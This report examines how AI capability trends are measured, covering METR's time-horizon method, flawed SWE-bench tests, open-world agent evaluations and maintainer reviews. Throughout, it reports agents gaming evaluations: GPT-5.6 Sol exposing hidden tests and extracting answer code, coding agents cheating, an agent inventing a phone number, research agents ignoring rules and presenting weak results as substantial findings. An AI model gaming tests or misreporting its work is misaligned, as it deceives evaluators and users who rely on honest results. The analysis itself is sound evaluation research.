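In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on an estimate of its time horizon. METR detected cheating, which includes reward hacking and strategies the task forbids, more often than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions sometimes included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

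METR's usual practice is to score these runs as failures, which gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring them as successes gives a horizon of over 270 hours. Discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the figures robust.

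METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, it can't count as fresh evidence for it.

Cheating affects the slope of the trend line if newer models cheat more. Strict scoring would then lower the latest horizons, while undetected cheating would inflate them. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions influence how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the test itself.

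### Faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified

A model that doesn't cheat can also get the wrong score if the program that checks its work is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, has 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. A repair counts as correct if it passes a set of software tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

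About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that worked only from the problem reports might therefore get stuck at around 84%, however capable it was, and a chart of later models' scores would level off. A model that remembered the official fixes could score higher without being better at programming. OpenAI picked problems that models failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems.

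Broken tasks distort benchmark results most near the top of the scale, where they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional network, had about three successful timings per task, and paid by the hour, so that slower work earned more money. METR also paid bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing tasks quickly and successfully, which weakens the objection about pay, but the objection about the sample is fair. METR itself says that its times are probably too long because the people it timed were new to the work.

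In a list for METR, Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would complete the tasks faster. Other methods would have produced longer estimates of task length. An ordinary average of the human times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean, and treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that a task takes more than six hours would raise the estimates further.

Nearly all of these errors affect the level of the trend line. If the people METR timed had taken twice as long as they should have on every task, the doubling time would not change.

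Estimated task times could distort the slope more. Fithian reports that 29% of the tasks, including 26 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR's Barry compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The corresponding factor for a single person's measured time was three.

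In data this noisy, the largest values are usually exaggerated, so METR probably overestimates the length of the longest tasks. This mostly inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration for this kind of reason. As a crude check, Barry capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

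*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, rejects human completion time as an axis altogether. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they need to answer a question depends on the question, what they know and what they can look up. Marcus and Davis argue that GPT-4 would have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another.

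Results from other benchmarks partly support METR's. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer work. It found that 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of the tasks that should be easy for people, so human time partly predicts difficulty for agents. The easy tasks that agents found hard usually demanded precise timing or checking what was on the screen. According to Kwa, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts them about two years behind at a doubling time of 131 days. He also says that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, does not predict whether a model will succeed, and that he still doesn't know why.

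### The statistical re-analysis of October 2026

Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested the link between human time and difficulty on METR's own data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. Instead of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they let the data determine the shape. In the fuller of their two models, a task *i* that takes people *T*ᵢ minutes has the difficulty

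θᵢ = *f*(log₂ *T*ᵢ) + family effect + task effect

where *f* is a smooth curve that can rise or stay level but can't fall. The family effect allows related tasks to be easier or harder together, and the task effect allows one task to differ from others of the same length. The probability *p* that AI model *j* succeeds depends on its ability αⱼ:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ

The slope β is the same for every AI model, as in Barry's best-performing version.

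Another parameter accounts for repeated runs by one model on one task. If these runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Running an agent six or eight times on a task therefore adds much less information than the same number of independent runs would, so METR needs more tasks rather than more runs to narrow its intervals.

To compare the versions, Fithian and Nguyen fitted each one to about four-fifths of the task families and scored its predictions on the remaining fifth. Both of their versions did better than Barry's shared-slope version on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the versions give nearly the same estimates.

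The disagreement comes from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A small change in a model's ability or in the tasks can therefore move the horizon a long way. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes is in this range, so Marcus and Davis picked a good example. But these data contradict their general claim that the axis makes no sense, because human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite.

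The growth still appears in the re-analysis. None of the fits uses release dates, and Fithian and Nguyen say they do not challenge the exponential trend. They also rescaled their ability scores αⱼ to METR's units and found that these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's trend line therefore seems to track a general ability at software tasks, which the hours measure only approximately.

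The label could fail on longer tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line as tasks get longer than 30 hours, where their data ends. If the curve flattened again there, moving from a one-day to a one-week horizon would be a much smaller advance than it appears on METR's chart.

The choice of curve matters less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated models' horizons on a large collection of mathematical programming puzzles, using both METR's logistic curve and a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on which people the models are compared with.

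### Tidy tasks and public solutions

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores each of their tasks. The agent does not have to interact with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and rarely fails because of a single mistake. Its environment also changes little unless the agent changes it.

Witkin argues that the headline result should have come from the messier half of the tasks, since it is closer to real work. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of that half. This is a strong objection to the estimate of how capable models are, but a weaker one to the estimate of how fast they are improving, because Kwa and colleagues found that success had been rising at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

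The public solutions that Witkin points out could affect the slope of METR's trend line, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn from them. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Of the 35 METR task families that Witkin could identify, 21 consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions.

METR's Barry recalculated the time horizons using only private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

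Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. Barry suspects that a few tasks simply have too much influence on the result. However, METR defines "public" much more narrowly than Witkin does, counting only about 15% of its suite, so the private set probably includes some tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

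### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If METR's trend came from quirks of its own tasks, other measures should not show it. The main alternative is Epoch AI's capability index, which also uses item response theory. It estimates a score for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce all the published results. Models tested on two benchmarks connect their scales, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, and a new benchmark can replace a saturated one without breaking the series. The drawback, as Fithian and Nguyen point out, is that an index point, unlike the hours METR uses, has no meaning outside the index.

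The best score on the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra 167 (September 2026), a rise of about 16 points a year. Like METR's results, the index shows fast progress since 2024, and for public models it shows little further acceleration in 2026. A steady rise in points is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because METR's method also treats ability as linear in the logarithm of the time horizon.

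METR spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the blogger Zvi acknowledges that the public models alone could instead show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

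This is the best evidence for an acceleration in 2026, but it has serious weaknesses. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle these doubts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

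### Horizons from other benchmarks

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to recognise shapes among scattered points. The author was unable to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach each of five scores on each task. The resulting time horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

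The estimates in hours are close to guesswork. The four models' predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the author's estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than the models'. Using the author's estimates to correct the rest changes the doubling time only to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8 months. METR's doubling time over nearly the same period is 4.3 months (131 days), which is inside the uncorrected interval and just outside the corrected one. The growth rates therefore agree fairly well.

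The WeirdML results also expose a weakness in the idea that a model has a single time horizon. When the author fitted separate curves for GPT-5 at low, medium and high target scores, the high targets gave shorter horizons. A task that needs one clever insight might take a person as long as one that needs a lot of routine code, but the author expects AI to have a huge advantage on the routine code. The WeirdML trend shows no bend in 2024, but it includes only a couple of earlier models, so a bend could easily go undetected.

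The UK AI Security Institute tracks agents on cybersecurity tasks, and by May 2026 its results were above the trend of the previous two years. It also estimates that METR's 80% horizons double every 4.2 months, but this estimate uses METR's measurements, so it can't confirm them.

*BRIDGE* (2026) calculates horizons for benchmarks that have no human completion times. It estimates each task's difficulty from how AI models perform, matches that scale to known human times, and predicts the human time for new tasks. This would make many more comparisons practical, but it only works if AI difficulty and human time are related in the same way on the new tasks. It would probably predict human times that are far too long for the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that people finish quickly and agents fail.

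### Training on tasks that programs can score

These checks are less independent than they look. WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, and METR supports WeirdML. More importantly, the checks all consist largely or entirely of tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI companies train their models on such tasks. In his list for METR, Kwa concludes that to write a gradable test that doesn't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which he calls hard.

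*How to game the METR plot* notes that the topic of every METR task is public, so a company could raise its score by training towards those topics, perhaps without meaning to, even if it never trains on the tasks themselves. Marcus and Davis had suspected in 2025 that developers were producing a lot of training data aimed at software benchmarks, and warned that progress could be slower on tasks whose answers a program can't verify.

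Task selection adds to the problem. Kwa says METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years, which probably favours the kinds of work where progress is quickest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks rather than messy, realistic ones because they need to be scored mechanically.

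The agreement between METR, Epoch AI and WeirdML makes it very unlikely that METR's trend is a product of its particular tasks, timings or curves. We can't tell from this agreement whether AI is improving at the same rate on work that no program can score, because the same training could have raised scores on all three. Another automatically scored benchmark would have the same limitation.

Results are much weaker on work that is harder to check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, and those tasks are far shorter than the week-long ones on METR's chart. Such results alone lower only the estimated level of ability, since a constant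 gap between benchmarks and real work would not change the doubling time. Naam claims that the gap has been growing, which would make the doubling time longer for real work than for benchmarks.

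## Case studies of agents on long, open-ended tasks

Case studies can test agents on work that automatic scoring leaves out, such as running a shop or answering a research question. Each case study produces a single result, so using them as evidence of how fast AI is progressing takes extra care.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues classify a test as an open-world evaluation by its overall pattern across five features: it runs in a live setting instead of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), the work would take a person days or weeks, there are few tasks, people may help with incidental obstacles, and evaluators judge the results mainly from the agent's logs.

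Claude Plays Pokémon, which Anthropic began livestreaming in February 2025, qualifies as an evaluation even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people followed in detail. Viewers saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet get stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours, whereas most children can finish the whole game in about 25. Anthropic also used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser because it wanted to fix them. Kapoor and colleagues count such real-world work as an evaluation only if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

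Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do with plenty of money and help, because an ability that takes $1,000 and close supervision today may soon be cheap and common. Early warning could help companies and governments. Such a test also helps forecasters determine when an ability first appears.

### CRUX and the App Store test

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly, and they plan a new one every one to two months. CRUX provides a clear statement of the ability being measured, a record of human help, public logs, and an account of the cost alongside the result. Kapoor and colleagues had found that almost every earlier open-world evaluation lacked at least one of these.

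For each test, the team picks a long real-world task and pairs it with a scaffold that could in theory let an agent finish it. People may help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, policy refusals and crashes, but they must record when, why and how they helped. The team stores the agent's actions, written reasoning and screenshots, then searches them for shortcuts, recoveries, false claims and the cause of any failure. The team never reads the logs in full, because those of a long run can fill hundreds of millions of tokens.

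The first test, the App Store task, was meant to show whether an agent could handle Apple's procedures. Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked for a simple app and counted the test as a success if the app was live in the store at the end. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, exposed faults in the scaffold that the team could fix before the test.

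The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes for about $25. It spent nearly all the rest of the $1,000 checking every five minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, without being prompted, it began delegating these checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Four of the five human interventions had little to do with the agent's ability. For example, Apple blocks software from approving two-factor logins, and its rules required a person to approve the release. Another of the four was a restart after OpenClaw crashed. The team counted the crash as an infrastructure fault but acknowledges that this was a judgement call. Someone evaluating the whole system, including the scaffold, could reasonably count it as a second failure.

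The team told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this does little harm in a test of capability, because an agent that succeeds has shown it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But the team suspects that these instructions encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for a real one.

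The result is good evidence that an agent could do nearly all of this procedure in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about harder submissions, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections and the agent never had to work out why an app was rejected and fix the problem. The team warned Apple about automated spam four weeks before publishing.

### A compiler, a web framework and a shop

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. He spent about $20,000 on the model. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system and passed a large share of the standard tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents were strong at writing code systematically and correcting it against tests, but weaker at complex optimisation and at finding subtle violations of the language's rules.

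People disagreed sharply about what the compiler showed. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics pointed to user complaints, including that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup. Kapoor and colleagues blame the disagreement on the project's failure to specify what it was measuring. The compiler was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can produce software fit for general use.

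Also in February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, on top of another tool called Vite. The announcement claimed coverage of 94% of Next.js for $1,100. Later analysts found persistent security weaknesses and doubted that the result would carry over to other kinds of software, because the agent had relied on tests and infrastructure that people had built for Next.js and Vite. Rebuilding existing software starts with a detailed specification and a way to check the work, and few other jobs come with either.

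Running a shop is an open-ended task with no test suite. In June 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that runs experiments of this kind, put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office. For several weeks it managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers who spent real money. It lost nearly all its revenue by planning poorly, inventing facts and giving excessive discounts. In the second phase, newer models ran the shop in several locations, and Anthropic advertised a profit every week. Staff at the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving everything away. In a third phase, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, told it to make a profit and let it hire human employees.

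Agents may be good at software and bad at business, but the compiler and shop projects also differed in other ways. Models from 2026 wrote the compiler, while the shop's worst results came from a model released in February 2025, so the comparison mixes a difference between tasks with a year of progress. Customers also tried to trick the agents in the shop, a problem the agents writing the compiler didn't face.

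### Unpublished research questions

Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that agents will take over AI research. Agents already do well at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, and in some experiments they have beaten experts at making small language models train faster. But a researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this part of the work with what they call a shadow evaluation.

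One case study used two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and were not yet public. Each paper's authors wrote down its main research question. An agent tried to answer the question without seeing the paper, and the authors reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The findings were not on the web or in any training data, so the agent couldn't look them up. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question, which conference reviewers have almost never done.

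Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for computing, a virtual machine and open web access. Kirgis and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.8 after dry runs with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and again used OpenClaw as the scaffold.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both.

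| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the reviewers criticized the agents' work for unprincipled choices of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing that made it hard to tell what mattered. But the reviewers were impressed by the research directions the agents initially proposed, which closely resembled those the authors themselves had taken.

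The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially, got negative results and abandoned the ideas. Small tests can easily miss real effects, so these results were weak evidence, but the agents presented them as substantial findings. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

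Lack of money or time doesn't explain this. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and with hours left, although they could see what they had spent and had instructions to use the rest. They also ignored rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Their papers would have failed the conference's formal requirements.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviews identified many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of running the new experiments that the criticism called for. The paper's coauthors disagree about why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents had committed to an early conclusion and could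 no longer use criticism productively.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models, with the same time and model budget. The outcome was similar, and nearly all the failures recurred. This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or one company's model caused them.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 60% of the time would fail twice in a row in 16% of such tests. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There is no human baseline, because nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The result is still more convincing than a bare score of zero out of two, because the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and found the same errors in separate runs, and because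 both papers fell well short of acceptable, with overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They recruited coauthors with other views and want people who disagree with them on the core team in future. They also apply Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If agents speed up engineering but keep failing at the other decisions in research, those decisions will limit the overall pace. In a hypothetical project where engineering takes half the time, agents that do it a hundred times faster would make the whole project only about twice as fast. That limit disappears if agents learn to make the other decisions too, so a forecast depends heavily on how quickly agents learn to do so.

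### METR's judgement tasks

METR has begun to track this kind of ability with the judgement tasks in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues concede in the update's title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

In one task, agents designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This resembles a shadow evaluation, because the graders do the same work for a living and would know whether they could use the result. Newsroom America reports that in another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These arguments have no answer key, so a model's measured performance depends on whose judgement sets the standard. A model could lose points because it reasons badly or because it weighs considerations differently from the people it's compared with.

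According to the same press account, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to contradict the finding that none of the designs was useful.

The two statements are consistent if a design can clear the bar without being useful. A design could be competent enough to pass as a reasonable attempt and still not be something METR would spend its own time building. This is the most likely reading, although Newsroom America doesn't define the bar. "None useful" then describes the current level, and the comparison with last year describes the direction of change.

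A forecaster who looked only at usefulness would see no progress, because the count is zero for every model, as it was for most models on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. The comparison with the bar does show a change. But we can't calculate a rate from two verbal grades a year apart, or tell whether the step from "borderline" to "useful" is as large as the last one or ten times larger. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

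### How single cases mislead

One run is weak evidence of reliability. ShellBench tests agents on everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, and its developers ran every task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that got the right result also broke at least one safety requirement.

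Reports of an agent's success can also understate how much people helped. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex failed and cheated. Claude Code succeeded when people guided it, and its network could carry out multi-step computations that were not in its training data. The company Intology announced that Zochi, its AI research system, had a paper accepted at ACL, a major conference on language technology. Kirgis and colleagues note that people had been involved in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and answering the conference's reviewers.

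Conference acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had run the process again. An AI system's paper may therefore be accepted as much because of luck as because of quality. Shadow evaluations replace hurried conference reviewers with experts on the exact question, which should make the grades better informed. But each paper gets only one set of scores, so we can't measure how much two such experts would differ.

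A failure is harder to interpret than a success because the agent may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. UA.News reports that the scaffold made more difference for stronger models, so testing with only one scaffold may increasingly underrate the best models. Trying a second scaffold, as Kirgis and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because both of their scaffolds could have lacked the same thing, such as a component that forces the agent to reconsider its plan every day.

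Most public information about open-world evaluations comes from the people who ran them. Kapoor and colleagues found little independent verification in their survey, and several of the best-known cases come from companies that sell the model or tool involved.

### When only successes reach the public

Suppose AI progress is either slow or fast. If it's slow, an agent has a 5% chance of completing some difficult task, and if it's fast, a 20% chance. One team announces in advance that it will try once and report the result, and the agent succeeds. Success was four times as likely under fast progress, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put 80% on fast.

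Now suppose that twenty teams try separately and the public hears about it if any of them succeeds. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds, when each has a chance *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% if progress is slow and 99% if it's fast. Because a success was likely either way, the news that an agent has done it raises the odds of fast progress by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.99/0.64). Someone who started at 50% for fast progress should move to 61%.

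| Separate attempts | Chance of a published success if progress is slow | If progress is fast | Ratio in favour of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |

Counting the missing failures can even reverse the conclusion. The public might see only an impressive demonstration whether one of the twenty attempts succeeded or four did. One success and nineteen failures would favour *slow* progress by about 6.5 to 1, because fast progress should have produced about four successes. Four successes would favour fast progress by about 16 to 1.

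Teams that use the same model and similar scaffolds tend to succeed or fail together, so twenty real attempts may amount to only five or ten independent ones, and a published success would lose less of its value as evidence. Publicity can also favour failures. If twenty teams try and the public hears only about one embarrassing failure, that report is almost no evidence of which kind of progress is occurring, because at least one failure was nearly certain under either.

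When a developer reports that an AI agent succeeded at a task, outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. Generating a paper with AI costs little, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers to conferences, report the acceptances and never disclose the rest. The AI company Sakana set a better example by disclosing that its AI Scientist-v2 had three papers in blind review at a workshop in 2025, and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can at least start from one success in three submissions.

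CRUX helps with this problem by announcing its planned subjects and publishing its logs. Teams could help more by registering each attempt before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that readers could see which attempts went unreported.

### From cases to a trend

A series of cases can measure progress if evaluators repeat the same task on successive models and count every run. The budget, the time limit, the help people may give and the standard of success have to stay the same. Among the well-known cases, the office shop comes closest, since it has run through several phases with newer models. But the number of locations changed along with the models, and in the second phase journalists were trying to break the agent. The shop went from heavy losses to weekly profits, probably because of both some real improvement in the agent and changes to the shop.

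Publishing the logs makes the App Store run harder to repeat, because a later model may find a full account of it on the web or learn it in training. Shadow evaluations avoid this by using a new unpublished paper each time, and Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-ups with newer models on a larger set. But some research questions are harder than others, and some authors are stricter. Evaluators could give each new question to both an old model and a new one and compare the two resulting papers, which would cancel out the question's difficulty.

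Cost is the other obstacle. Evaluators would need about 39 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs would cost $39,000 per model at the App Store test's price and $780,000 at the compiler's, not counting the cost of reading the logs. Evaluators would need fewer runs if they graded partial progress, because the grades would distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that made no progress.

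METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment guards against mistaking a difference between people for a difference between models, and a script's running time shows degrees of improvement rather than only pass or fail.

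A program can also check this measure, so the pilot can't fill the gap that the judgement tasks exposed. For those tasks, human graders would have to apply the same standard every year. The safest way is to have them score the work of old and new models together, without knowing which model produced which. Otherwise, more lenient grading might make it look as if a model had gone from failing to passing.

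## Studies that test whether benchmark success carries over to useful work

An agent's work can pass an automatic test and still be unusable. Several studies have measured how often this happens, or how much agents add to real projects. Forecasters need to know how large the gap between benchmark success and useful work is and whether it is changing, because a constant gap only makes the predicted date later, while a growing one makes the predicted rate of progress wrong.

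### Automatic and human scoring of the same work

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* scored the same agent's work both ways on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the original developer's tests.

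The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was good enough for a project to accept without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed the tests. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole task. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These figures suggest that the agent's drafts were useful, but METR's staff made the estimates by comparing each draft with the finished human solution, which a developer facing the problem for the first time wouldn't have.

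The sample is so small that even if 18% of such submissions were usable, a reviewer would find none in 15 about one time in twenty. The two projects also have strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold. But a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what you would expect from a model with a one-hour time horizon, so the tasks were not unusually hard, and most of the shortfall came from the stricter grading.

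### Maintainers' review of SWE-bench solutions

METR (2026) followed this in March with a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each solution.

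The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that inconsistency among reviewers would not lower the models' results. The corrected approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

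The correction matters a great deal because the gap is 35 points without it. With only 47 human solutions, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. A check of 27 problems found only one exception, but OpenAI's audit had just found faulty tests in most of the hard problems it examined, so METR may have undercounted acceptable solutions.

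METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Better prompting might also fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

The newer models failed for less serious reasons. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. Even so, the gap between the two scores widened by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR considers this weak evidence. Counting only models that were the best available at release cuts the figure to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and on one of the three projects the gap narrowed.

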